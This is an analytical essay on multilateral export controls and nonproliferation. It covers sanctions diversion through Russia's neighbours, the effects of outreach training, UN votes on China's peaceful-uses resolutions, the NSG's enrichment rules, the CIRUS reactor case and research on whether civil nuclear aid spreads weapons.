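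Some goods never reached the country named in the paperwork. In a later version of the study, Chupilkin and colleagues describe shipments that leave Europe for a neighbour of Russia, travel through Russia and disappear on the way. The exporting country records the export, but the destination never records an import. In their slides, *Lost in transit, and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov suggest that exports crossing a sanctioned country may deserve special scrutiny. Kazakh officers can't inspect goods that never arrive, so the growth in recorded exports to Kazakhstan partly reflects a weakness that only the exporting country can fix, by asking for proof of delivery or refusing the route through Russia.

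The index scores of the intermediate countries rose during the same period.

| Country | 2021/22 score | 2023/24 score | Relation to the NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 847 | 899 | Adherent |
| Kazakhstan | 724 | 842 | Participant |
| Georgia | 726 | 827 | Neither |
| Armenia | 786 | 804 | Neither |
| Türkiye | 663 | 738 | Participant |
| Kyrgyzstan | 687 | 712 | Neither |
| Uzbekistan | 519 | 654 | Neither |
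| World average | 546 | 579 | |

Albright and colleagues gathered the data for the later edition in 2022 and 2023, when the rerouting was well under way. They found that the 18 countries on the American list of common transhipment points scored above the world average in all five areas of the index. This is partly because countries with a lot of trade have more reason to build controls and are also more attractive to traffickers. A country can score well and still be used for smuggling, though this doesn't mean that controls attract it. Albright and colleagues also identified Estonia, Finland and Latvia, all EU members with scores above 980, as routes to Russia.

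IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* says that flows of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025, so diversion through these countries was continuing three years after the sanctions began. The high-priority list covers items that Western governments particularly want to keep from Russia's arms industry, from capacitors to ball bearings. The report does not establish that total evasion grew, because flows of other items may have fallen.

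### How far the purpose of the controls excuses the result

Donors can fairly reply that they built these systems to stop weapons of mass destruction, and that enforcing sanctions on Russia is a different task. Albright and colleagues point out that many goods important to Russia's military programmes were on no national control list. Exporters needed a licence for these goods only if the end use or end user was restricted, and Russian buyers used resales and third parties to conceal both. A well-trained officer could therefore apply the national list correctly and still let the goods through.

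The officer might also have had no legal grounds to stop it. Russia's veto in the Security Council prevented UN sanctions over the invasion, so the bans came from the EU, the United States and other governments. Kazakhstan and Armenia never agreed to enforce them, and Resolution 1540 does not oblige either country to join an embargo on ball bearings. Russia also participates in the NSG, and before 2022 suppliers generally treated it as a partner in preventing proliferation.

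A customs union with Russia made the task harder still for Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, because goods move between the member countries with minimal border checks. A licensing law has much less effect if no officer examines the cargo as it leaves. Albright and colleagues criticise Kyrgyzstan for failing to adjust its controls to compensate. It could, for instance, have checked sensitive goods when they entered the country or asked importers to account for where they sold them. These measures would have cost a small economy money and annoyed Russia, its much larger neighbour.

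These points are a good excuse, especially for the officials the programmes trained, but not a complete one. P2P teaches skills such as checking whether a buyer is genuine, recognising an implausible order and tracing a re-export, which work just as well for electronics bound for Russia. An officer doesn't need a specialised list to suspect a month-old trading company that orders more microchips than all of Kyrgyzstan could use. Where a country has a catch-all control, officials can also act on such orders when the goods are unlisted.

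They also leave the exporting states with the same problem. If Germany sells a machine for use in Kazakhstan and it ends up in a Russian arms factory, that is diversion, whether or not anyone in Kazakhstan broke a local law. The episode therefore shows a limit of control assistance. Donors can help a government control the trade it already wants to control, but the training gives them no say in which trade that is.

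*The Eurasian roundabout* compares sanctioned products with others. Researchers could test the donors' excuse by also comparing sanctioned goods that were on the international dual-use lists before 2022 with those that governments restricted only because of the war. If partner countries were enforcing the controls they had learned about, exports through them should have grown less for the goods listed earlier. The test would be rough, because tariff codes don't match control-list entries, but it would help to show whether the training had failed or donors were expecting something new from it.

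### Training, threats and market pressure

States often receive training and pressure at the same time, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other. *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, a study of dual-use trade, notes that compliance with export controls varies even though Resolution 1540 commits every state to them. American training could help by giving poorer states access to expertise. But a state may know how to comply and still decide that complying is not in its interest, and in that case only changing its incentives will help.

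The cases suggest that incentives mattered more than training for passing laws. Malaysia acted when a new prime minister wanted better relations with Washington, and the Emirates acted when closer scrutiny threatened their trade. Albright and colleagues report that Taiwan aligned its lists of goods restricted for Russia and Belarus with the American lists after the United States named it as a transhipment point. Taiwan already had advanced industry and capable officials, so training is an unlikely explanation. These are only a few cases, though, and researchers are more likely to write about a threat that was followed by a law than about one that was ignored.

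Companies can put pressure on a country without any government threatening it. A manufacturer that fears prosecution at home may refuse to sell to a country with a bad reputation, or demand more paperwork from every customer there. Honest importers then have a reason to ask their own government for better controls. The same fear may explain why P2P tells partner countries that effective controls will attract investors. But this pressure has less effect when the illegal trade is very profitable, as it probably was for companies reselling Western goods to Russia.

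Pressure has weaknesses too. A government that acts only to avoid a penalty can pass a law and publish a control list but leave the licensing office with three employees. Customs officers also don't learn to recognise a centrifuge part because their government was threatened. Training probably contributes most after a government has decided to act, by shortening the time between the law and the first competent refusal. In the Philippines that period was at least five years, even with help from three donors.

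Suppliers and middlemen frequently ship goods through third countries to avoid scrutiny, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Neither training nor a general threat to the country solves this further enforcement problem. A middleman compares the profit from a shipment with the chance of arrest. If that chance is very small, a heavier penalty may not change his mind, and a slightly higher chance in one port may only send him to another. Donors would therefore do better to strengthen neighbouring ports together than to perfect the controls of one. Controls at a single port still do some good when a trafficker moves, because the longer route costs him money and gives other officials a chance to catch him.

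The disruption of American foreign assistance in 2025 may eventually allow a better test of what training adds. Some partner countries may have lost planned courses because of budget decisions in Washington, not because of their own conduct. If so, researchers could compare their later licensing decisions and list updates with those of similar countries whose training continued. They would have to allow for help from other donors and any new American trade threats in the same period, but the comparison would still come closer to isolating the effect of training than the existing index scores or trade data do.

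## Whether outreach reduced resentment

Resentment is easier to observe than diversion, which smugglers hide. Governments openly criticise the supplier regimes in speeches, vote for critical resolutions, refuse to adopt controls, and sometimes propose rules to replace the suppliers' own. A speech involves almost no effort or risk for a government, and a vote only a little more. Refusing to control exports would put it in breach of Resolution 1540, and negotiating a rival system would take years, so these last two actions are better evidence of deep resentment.

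Outreach doesn't seem to have reduced public objections, which have spread since 2021 even though the EU's P2P programme began training officials in 2004. But it may have helped keep the objections out of day-to-day work on controls. Several of the objecting states follow the regimes' rules at home, and China has dropped its call for a new system.

### Four different complaints

The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, objects to being excluded from rule-making. Maletta and colleagues report that it wants proliferation concerns addressed in universal agreements that every state can help negotiate. A dispute about nuclear inspections shows why membership matters. Since 2011, the NSG guidelines have required states receiving enrichment and reprocessing technology to have an additional protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access to sites and information.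 Brazil opposes such protocols, arguing that they burden states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers neglect disarmament. The guidelines accept a regional system of nuclear accounting as an alternative, apparently to accommodate the joint inspections that Brazil and Argentina already had. Both countries belong to the NSG and could have blocked the rule. Egypt also rejects the protocol as a condition of cooperation, but it is not a member and could only object in a submission to the UN.

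Another complaint is about denied technology. Article IV of the NPT gives its parties the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses, and the chemical and biological weapons conventions contain similar wording. Developing states read this as an obligation on suppliers. The United States has replied that the right is conditional, and that a supplier may first judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's non-proliferation aims. France once argued that the right covers only non-sensitive items, but added that the NSG's rules for those items might be too strict. Briefings can correct the mistaken belief that listed items are banned, but they can't settle the dispute over what the treaty entitles a state to buy.

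Cuba and Iran complain mainly about American and European sanctions. The export-control regimes don't impose sanctions and receive this complaint only because critics treat every trade restriction as an export control. A regime's chair can explain the difference during a visit but can't lift the sanctions.

The remaining complaint is about unequal treatment. Pakistan objects to India's exemption from NSG rules, for example, and Arab states make a similar objection about Israel. These governments may accept that nuclear exports need conditions but resent the exceptions that suppliers make for their friends. Outreach can worsen this resentment, because officials who hear the rules presented as neutral and technical may ask why India is exempt.

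### The quarrel in the weapons treaties

The Australia Group began work while governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. As Brockmann recounts, non-aligned states argued that the convention's article on economic and technological development would rule out barriers to trade in chemicals. The group's participants answered that their controls served the convention's purpose. When the group added biological items in 1991, the same dispute arose in talks on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

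The group's guidelines include a promise meant to meet the objection. A state that adopts them undertakes not to impede trade or cooperation that "could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons. But the group controls items such as glass-lined reactors precisely because they could contribute, so the promise is weaker than it seems. For almost any listed item, the exporting government still has to decide whether the sale is acceptable, and the promise includes no criteria for deciding.

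The debate over export controls became less hostile in the early 2000s. Brockmann attributes this partly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which more governments saw the controls as a way to keep weapons from terrorists. Resolution 1540 then gave controls a basis in international law. P2P also started in 2004, and training may have helped governments get used to export controls. But the attacks and the resolution would probably have softened the debate without any outreach, so it is hard to give outreach much credit.

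The improvement didn't last. States had continued to argue about controls under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the argument became more heated during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they also disagreed about sharing vaccines and the technology to make them. In 2021 China raised the nuclear, chemical and biological disputes together in the UN General Assembly.

### The peaceful-uses resolutions

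China has proposed a resolution on peaceful uses of technology four times, in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The resolutions are not binding. The first three reaffirm that measures against weapons of mass destruction should not limit states' right to technology for peaceful purposes, and they express concern about "undue" restrictions on trade. The Assembly adopted all three, with these votes:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
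|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 30 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 18 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 11 |

The first three columns of figures come from Maletta and colleagues, and the last is the remainder of the UN's 193 members. Support rose by 27 votes between 2021 and 2024, but opposition did not fall. Abstentions fell by only 8, so most of the net gain came from a drop in the number of states that did not vote. Some of the states that did not vote in 2021 may already have agreed with China.

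China also campaigned for votes. In September 2024 it held a summit with 53 African countries, and their joint declaration committed all of them to support the resolution. An African government's vote that December might therefore reflect its relations with China more than any experience with the NSG. But China would have found it harder to win those promises if the governments had been content with the existing controls.

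The text changed as support grew. The 2022 version called for the regimes to be "open to participation by all states". The 2024 version asks only that they be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", which leaves participants free to decide whom to admit. The 2024 version is also harsher about restrictions that individual governments impose. Earlier versions stated that undue restrictions "persist", whereas this one describes them as "increasing" and criticises "unilateral coercive measures". A government could therefore vote for it because of American sanctions, without objecting to the Australia Group in particular.

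China also moderated its plans for a rival system. In 2022 it proposed that states look into negotiating a universal framework for export controls through the General Assembly, and it recommended a UN group to work on peaceful uses. Its 2024 position paper contained neither proposal. China instead asked that developing countries be guaranteed a part in making the rules, and the resolution suggested only that states might draw up guiding principles. As a participant in the NSG, China can already block changes to the group's rules, so it would lose some influence if a universal body replaced the group.

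Several states and commentators think China's resolution is really aimed at the American-led controls on semiconductors and other advanced technology. The United States justifies those controls by pointing to China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian and military industries. But American officials have also described controls as a way to stay ahead in key technologies, which makes it easier for critics to claim that security is a pretext. China took its complaint about the semiconductor controls to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. Brockmann gives more weight to older grievances among developing states over sanctions, national controls and particular licensing decisions. Both explanations could be right, since China may have written the resolution for different reasons than Jordan had for supporting it.

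The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the fourth resolution on 31 October 2026, Beijing time, according to *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. The resolution urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. *中国提交的决议再获高票通过 外交部：构筑“科技铁幕”不得人心* (2026), from the same outlet, reports that a foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the full Assembly's adoption on 4 December. He linked the resolution to artificial intelligence, which he said was developing rapidly while the technology gap between rich and poor countries widened. He called the majority large but gave no figures, so his account doesn't show whether support was still growing.

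A separate vote that November suggests the same complaint is spreading to AI. Russia proposed a resolution on non-military AI, written with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian trade press report, says the five countries called for wider access for developing countries and warned against a few companies and states monopolising the technology. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. CNews reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 and adds that the United States and the EU objected. Russia's deputy ambassador presented the Western votes as an attempt to delay important decisions. But the dispute was also about how far the UN should be involved in governing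 AI, so countries that voted against the draft did not necessarily oppose sharing technology.

### Using the votes as a test

If outreach reduces resentment, the states that have received the most should be among the least likely to support the resolutions. Kazakhstan was the Australia Group's only adherent during the first three votes and had regular contact with the group, yet it voted for all three resolutions. Chile abstained each time, both before and after it announced in 2022 that it intended to adhere.

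Membership fits the voting pattern better. All 42 states in the Australia Group abstained on or voted against each resolution, as Brockmann points out. India, a participant since 2018, abstained three times. Having a say in the rules may make a government less hostile to them. It could equally be that the group admits states that are already sympathetic, or that participants avoid voting for a text that criticises it. India's votes don't help to tell us which explanation is right, because the Assembly hadn't voted on any such resolution before India joined.

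NSG membership has had much less effect. Belarus, China, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa all participate in the NSG, and all voted for the three resolutions. Brazil abstained in 2022 but voted in favour in 2024, as its term as NSG chair was ending. Argentina, the previous chair, went from abstaining to voting against. Both countries had changed presidents in 2023, and a change in foreign policy seems more likely to explain their votes than any change in how the NSG treated them. Brazil may also have liked the revised text. In 2021 its delegate explained an abstention by saying that the draft left out proposals to balance it, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 61 Texts*.

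The next table covers six countries. Each is in P2P's current project or has been counted as a partner by researchers, and Maletta and colleagues or Brockmann report its votes on all three resolutions. The table leaves out China, once also a P2P partner, because China wrote the resolutions.

| P2P partner | Position in the regimes in 2024 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Australia Group participant, NSG adherent | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
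| Jordan | NSG adherent | For | For | For |
| Kazakhstan | NSG participant, Australia Group adherent | For | For | For |
| Pakistan | NSG adherent | For | For | For |
| South Africa | NSG participant | For | For | For |
| United Arab Emirates | NSG adherent | For | For | For |

Five of the six supported every resolution, and none opposed any. We can't conclude from the table that European assistance fails to win friends or that it creates opponents.

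The choice of countries is one problem, because Maletta and colleagues name most of them for votes that look odd for states that participate in the NSG or follow its guidelines. P2P's partners in South East Europe might have voted very differently, since several want to join the EU and have reason to vote with it. There is also no earlier vote for comparison, because P2P began long before the first resolution. Nobody can observe how Jordan would have voted before it received any help. Without that help, its government might have voted the same way and criticised the regimes more harshly in public.

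The way donors choose partners also makes it hard to measure assistance's effect on resentment, as it does with diversion. Donors favour busy trading countries, which buy a lot of controlled technology on terms that others set and so may have more to complain about than countries that trade little. If so, partners would support the resolutions more often than non-partners even if assistance had made every partner friendlier.

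Researchers could learn more from votes on individual paragraphs. In 2021 the First Committee voted separately on whether to keep two paragraphs before approving the whole draft. Switzerland said it opposed the draft because the second and third paragraphs wrongly challenged the regimes' legitimacy. A state that voted for the resolution but against a paragraph like these would probably want more cooperation without objecting much to the regimes themselves. Comparing how partners and similar non-partners voted on such paragraphs would test outreach more fairly than comparing their votes on the whole text.

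Governments' actions at home are more encouraging for the suppliers. Jordan, Pakistan and the Emirates voted for the resolutions but did not withdraw their promises to follow the NSG guidelines. Viet Nam's delegate supported the first resolution in committee, citing every state's right to technology for peaceful purposes, and the country later worked with European and American experts on an export-control law. Diplomats in New York and licensing officials at home have different jobs, and a government may see no contradiction in controlling its exports while demanding better access to imports. Outreach may have improved relations with the licensing officials, and the votes would not show it.

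Some states outside the Australia Group oppose China's resolutions. Two of the group's 42 member states, India and Mexico, abstained in 2024, so at most 40 members voted against that year's text. At least 13 of the 53 votes against it therefore came from outside the group. These votes don't show that briefings persuaded those states, because US allies and candidates for EU membership had other reasons to oppose a Chinese resolution.

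### The suppliers' reply

Suppliers answer the complaint about denied technology by saying that they refuse very little. The NSG claimed in a 2022 paper that participants had refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside IAEA safeguards. If this is right, most of the non-aligned states that complain about nuclear export controls have rarely, if ever, lost a purchase because of them. But the NSG neither collects nor publishes figures on approvals and denials, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

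The EU publishes figures on licence denials. In 2022, its governments denied 813 licences for dual-use goods, covering 0.04 per cent of EU exports, according to Maletta and colleagues. The EU concludes that its controls are proportionate and don't hinder legitimate trade.

The percentage looks small partly because it compares refusals with all exports, most of which never needed a licence. Only about 2 per cent of exports fell under the controls, and governments refused about 2 per cent of those. That rate is still low, and it is a better one to quote to a sceptical importer.

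Research on nuclear power also gives the suppliers some support. Studies of why civil nuclear programmes succeed or fail mostly point to domestic politics, economics and nuclear accidents, and tend not to identify export controls as a major cause of failure. This is good evidence against the claim that the NSG keeps poor countries from having nuclear power. It is weaker evidence about whether controls hinder a university or small manufacturer that needs one controlled machine, because the studies cover national programmes.

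### What denial figures leave out

A denial appears in the statistics only if somebody applies for a licence and an authority refuses it. Suppose a vaccine maker in an African country asks ten European companies for a fermenter on the Australia Group's list. Nine say they don't sell to that country because the paperwork would cost more than the profit. The tenth applies for a licence and receives it after eight months. The official record shows one application and no denials, but the vaccine maker has lost nine of its ten possible suppliers, waited eight months, and may have had to pay more.

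A laboratory that expects licensing problems may choose older equipment that needs no licence, or buy from a country with looser controls. Authorities may also informally discourage an exporter from applying. The 813 includes none of these cases, but a foreign ministry may well hear about them from its own companies and scientists.

A company might turn down an order because it fears sanctions, doubts that the buyer can pay, or cannot service equipment so far away, so not all of this can be blamed on the regimes. The published figures don't show whether the lost orders are a small problem or a large one. They also don't show how many EU denials concerned nuclear, chemical or biological goods, because the EU doesn't break its denials down by control-list category.

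Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. Licensing offices already know how long they take to decide applications, and could publish the average for each destination. They could also survey exporters anonymously about which enquiries the exporters turned down and why. If exporters were turning away many harmless buyers because they misunderstood the rules, giving exporters clearer guidance would help those buyers more than giving the buyers' governments another briefing.

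Even with perfect figures, we could assess only the complaint about denied technology, not the one about exclusion. A state that is never refused technology can still resent that exports to it need a licence, especially if exports to some of its neighbours don't.

### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the NPT meet every few years to review it. Their 2022 conference ended without an agreed text, after deep disagreement about how to balance peaceful uses with export controls and stronger inspections. The next one ended in May 2026, also without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Export controls were only one of many disputes at the 2026 conference, alongside the war in Ukraine, Iran's nuclear programme and disarmament, so it would be wrong to blame them for the failure.

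The arguments about controls had hardly changed. The United Nations' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), a transcript of a meeting on 4 May, records Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, calling on states not to place any restriction on nuclear transfers to treaty parties with comprehensive safeguards agreements. These agreements put all of a country's nuclear material under IAEA inspection. The EU replied that export controls are fundamental to meeting the treaty's obligations, and that the regimes make legitimate trade easier by keeping the rules predictable.

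Much of this disagreement is about how much inspection is enough. The EU regards a comprehensive agreement plus an additional protocol as the current standard. Libya, speaking for the Arab Group, insisted that the protocol is voluntary. Maletta and colleagues report that 182 states had comprehensive agreements at the end of 2024, and 142 of them also had a protocol. The other 40 therefore met the standard the Non-Aligned Movement accepts but not the one the EU prefers.

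The suppliers have a good practical argument. Without an additional protocol, the IAEA can't confirm that a country has no undeclared nuclear material, and Iraq's secret programme showed how much inspectors could miss. But critics are right that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only safeguards and doesn't mention the protocol, which the IAEA didn't approve until 1997. Each side already understands what the other wants, so explaining the NSG's rules better wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

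In its statement, the Arab Group also demanded stricter controls. It called for a complete ban on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty and expressed concern about any further exemptions from what it called the strict NSG rules. These critics were defending a rule that the NSG had written and then waived for India. The suppliers could meet this objection by refusing further exemptions, without admitting a new participant or transferring any technology, though they would have to turn down profitable sales and disappoint some allies.

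## What happened when suppliers also transferred technology

Many governments that criticise export controls want reactors, medical isotopes and trained scientists, which they can't get from a briefing on the rules. Nuclear suppliers have provided all three since the 1950s, before the NPT or the NSG existed. They had to decide which technology to share, on what terms, and what to do when a recipient broke its promises.

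### How nuclear technology reaches other states

| Route | Who pays | What the recipient gets | Main conditions | Who can stop supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA technical cooperation | IAEA members, through voluntary contributions, plus a small share from the recipient | Experts, training, equipment | Peaceful use, safety, physical protection, and safeguards on sensitive projects | The IAEA's Board of Governors |
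| Peaceful Uses Initiative | Donors, on top of their other contributions | Extra money for IAEA projects | Those of the project it supports | The Board, or a donor that stops giving |
| US 123 agreements | Usually the buyer, on commercial terms | Reactors, fuel, equipment, technical information | Safeguards, physical security, US consent to certain later uses | US licensing authorities and the president, while Congress can block a new agreement |
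| Euratom agreements | The buyer, or both sides for joint research | Nuclear material, equipment, exchanges of experts | Set in each agreement | National licensing authorities, or either party |

The technical cooperation programme is the route most open to poor countries. A government proposes a project, such as its first radiotherapy clinic, and the Board approves it as part of a two-year programme. The IAEA then sends experts, trains local staff and buys equipment. Other projects use radiation to breed better crops or control insect pests. Maletta and colleagues also mention projects to detect pollutants and find water.

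A state does not need a comprehensive safeguards agreement to receive this help. Pakistan, for example, takes part in the programme although the IAEA does not inspect all its nuclear activities. Instead, the IAEA's 1979 rules set conditions for each project. They are strictest in four sensitive areas, which include enrichment and reprocessing. But Maletta and colleagues point out that a project might provide nuclear or dual-use items, or related knowledge, that fall outside these areas. Some recipients think the conditions already go too far. Brazil argues that the IAEA should not make nuclear safety and security measures a condition of cooperation.

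The Board can withdraw help, as it did in 2007 when it suspended a number of Iran's projects after the Security Council restricted nuclear assistance to the country. Because projects in medicine and agriculture could continue, the Board was able to respond to the breach without cutting Iran off completely.

The IAEA launched the Peaceful Uses Initiative in 2010 to raise money for projects that its main fund could not cover. Donors can choose which projects to support, so one that interests none of them may wait indefinitely, as may a request to the 1540 Committee. In 2022 several NPT parties also started a Sustained Dialogue on Peaceful Uses, which introduces governments to companies and development agencies but has no fund of its own. Non-aligned states keep asking richer countries to maintain their contributions to technical cooperation, which suggests that they value the programme and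 don't take its funding for granted.

A 123 agreement, named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act, covers larger transfers. It allows American companies to apply for licences to export reactors and fuel. In return, the partner accepts IAEA safeguards and standards of physical security. The partner also needs American consent before it passes the items to another country, or enriches or reprocesses material covered by the agreement. If a partner without nuclear weapons tests one, the United States can stop cooperating and ask for its exports back. Maletta and colleagues note that these agreements also serve American foreign and economic policy, so a partner may reasonably wonder whether Washington would use its consent rights only to prevent proliferation.

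Whether one country can cut off supply also depends on other suppliers. An American company built two power reactors at Tarapur in India, and the United States agreed to provide their fuel. A 1978 American law then required buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, and India refused. The United States ended its deliveries, but France took over in the early 1980s, so India kept the reactors running without accepting the new American condition.

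Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has agreements with Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Uzbekistan and the United States, among others. Several of these partners are major suppliers themselves, so the agreements are partly about trade between equals.

### Cooperation under the chemical and biological conventions

The chemical and biological weapons conventions also promise exchanges for peaceful purposes, but less technology moves through their institutions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) trains chemists, supports laboratories and research, and runs a centre for chemistry and technology in the Netherlands. It pays for this from its own budget and voluntary contributions. The OPCW can teach a chemist from a developing country to run an analytical laboratory, but a drug company in that country still has to buy a glass-lined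 reactor commercially, and the exporting government decides whether to license the sale.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable organisation, only a small support unit in Geneva. Its members have a database for matching requests with offers of help, but this falls well short of a technical cooperation programme. In 2022 their review conference asked a working group to develop two mechanisms, one for international cooperation and assistance and one for reviewing advances in science. Negotiators have discussed a voluntary fund and a body to guide its use.

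The cooperation mechanism was still unfinished in June 2026, when the Australia Group urged progress on it and the head of the support unit briefed the group's participants. Their support is useful because many of them could afford to finance the mechanism. However, the group did not promise any money in its statement, and a mechanism that only circulates requests would do little for a laboratory that needs equipment.

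Suppliers therefore have less to offer or withdraw under these conventions than in the nuclear field. A country that loses a training place can look for another course, but it may have to shut down a power station if it loses its fuel supplier. This gives nuclear suppliers more influence after the sale, though their mistakes can also have worse consequences.

### The CIRUS reactor

India's CIRUS reactor is the clearest case of a supplier's mistake. Canada agreed in 1956 to build the reactor near Bombay as foreign aid, and the United States supplied the heavy water. The reactor started up in 1960, before a standard system of international inspections existed.

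The same features that made CIRUS a good research reactor made it a good source of plutonium. Its heavy water allowed it to run on natural uranium, so India could make the fuel without an enrichment plant. In any uranium reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, but fuel that stays in for a long time also accumulates types of plutonium that make a bomb harder to design. The operators of CIRUS could remove the fuel early, when the plutonium was better suited to weapons. Indian engineers then separated it chemically at a nearby plant they had completed in the mid-1960s.

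India had promised both suppliers that it would use the reactor and heavy water for peaceful purposes. But neither contract gave anyone the right to inspect the reactor or defined "peaceful". The lack of a definition left room for a dispute, because several governments then thought nuclear explosions might be useful for digging canals or releasing natural gas. The NPT itself has an article on the benefits of peaceful explosions.

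In 1971 Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian technology or material in an explosion. Gandhi did not accept his interpretation of the two countries' agreements. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called the explosion peaceful. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it permanently in 1976, but India continued to operate the reactor until 2010.

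By the definition used here, this was diversion, because neither supplier had authorised the use. The reactor was where Canada had sent it, in the hands of the government that had promised to use it peacefully. No smuggler or false end user was involved, so customs checks could not have prevented the diversion.

The transfer's effect is less clear. India had able physicists, and in the 1980s it completed its own larger plutonium-producing reactor. It could probably have reached a test without CIRUS, but several years later and at greater expense. Inspections might also have been less effective than they seem. An inspector could have reported missing plutonium, but India was outside the NPT and might have accepted the diplomatic consequences. Canada and the United States would at least have known sooner, while they were still supplying other equipment that India wanted.

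### Separating reactors from enrichment and reprocessing

The usual response to CIRUS was to inspect reactors more thoroughly, but suppliers also began to treat enrichment and reprocessing differently from other nuclear technologies. Enrichment increases the share of uranium that splits easily. Most power reactors use uranium with a share of 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel, as India did. A country with inspected reactors but neither kind of plant would have great difficulty making a bomb from its fuel.

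In the mid-1970s suppliers were still willing to sell these plants. West Germany agreed to provide Brazil with reactors and with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea gave up its purchase in 1976 under American pressure, and France withdrew from the Pakistani project in 1978. In guidelines published that year, the NSG asked suppliers to use restraint in such sales but did not say which buyers to refuse.

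After the exposure of the Khan network, the United States proposed a simple answer. Suppliers would refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Other NSG participants objected, partly because this would have permanently divided countries according to what they had built by 2004. The group spent years negotiating criteria that a newcomer could at least in principle meet, and adopted them in 2011. The buyer should:

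- belong to the NPT and comply with its safeguards obligations;
- have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, or meanwhile the regional alternative that suits Argentina and Brazil;
- follow the NSG guidelines and have reported to the Security Council that it has effective export controls;
- give the supplier's government binding assurances about peaceful use, safeguards and resale;
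- meet international standards for nuclear security and safety.

A supplier may still refuse a buyer that meets all of these conditions. Suppliers of enrichment plants should also try to deliver them in a form the buyer cannot copy. A European company has sold centrifuges to plants in the United States and France on this basis. Its own specialists control access to the machines, so the customer gets enriched uranium without learning how to build a centrifuge.

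The condition on export controls is unusual because it makes technology transfer depend on the buyer's own controls. A state that wants technology for the most sensitive plants has to show that it can stop others from taking it. A customer for an ordinary reactor doesn't have to meet the full list of conditions.

It is hard to tell whether the 2011 rule has prevented any sales, because suppliers had rarely offered these plants to new countries since the 1970s. The rule also did nothing about secret trade. Pakistan obtained centrifuge designs through Khan's work in the Netherlands, not through an export that the Dutch government had approved.

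Suppliers have tried to make the restriction easier to accept by offering fuel instead. Under the NSG guidelines, suppliers should help recipients obtain nuclear material for peaceful use and encourage them to buy it on the international market, according to Maletta and colleagues. The IAEA also keeps a reserve of uranium for reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. The first uranium arrived in 2019, and a member state can buy from the reserve if political events interrupt its normal supply and it meets the IAEA's conditions. This reduces one practical reason for building an enrichment plant, but it doesn't satisfy a government that sees enrichment as a matter of rights or prestige.

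The United Arab Emirates accepted the separation completely. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, and a South Korean company then built four power reactors there. So far, the arrangement has supplied electricity without spreading the most dangerous technology. But the Emirates still backed the peaceful-uses resolutions despite its generous access to nuclear technology, as did Kazakhstan, which has a Euratom agreement and hosts the fuel reserve.

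### Whether civil assistance spreads nuclear weapons

CIRUS shows that civil assistance can contribute to a bomb. Political scientists have tried to determine how often it does by comparing many countries over several decades.

Matthew Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, compiled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000. Comparing countries year by year, he found that those with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He argues that civil assistance gives a country trained people and equipment, which make a later weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed. A government that would never have started from nothing may then be tempted when a dangerous neighbour appears. He concluded that even seemingly harmless help, such as training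 scientists, adds to the risk.

Four critics, Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor, replied in the same journal in 2010, and Fuhrmann defended his conclusion. One difficulty for his argument is that a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements, which provide cover and useful skills. The agreements would then predict a weapons programme without causing it. Showing that an agreement came before the programme does not fully solve this, because leaders can keep their intentions secret for years.

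The agreements also vary greatly in what they lead to: one might produce a reactor, another a few scientific visits or nothing. Kroenig had argued in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that the type of help matters most. He found that countries receiving sensitive assistance, such as enrichment or reprocessing plants, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but he did not find the same for ordinary civil cooperation. This supports the distinction suppliers have made since the 1970s, whereas Fuhrmann's result suggests that they trust it too much.

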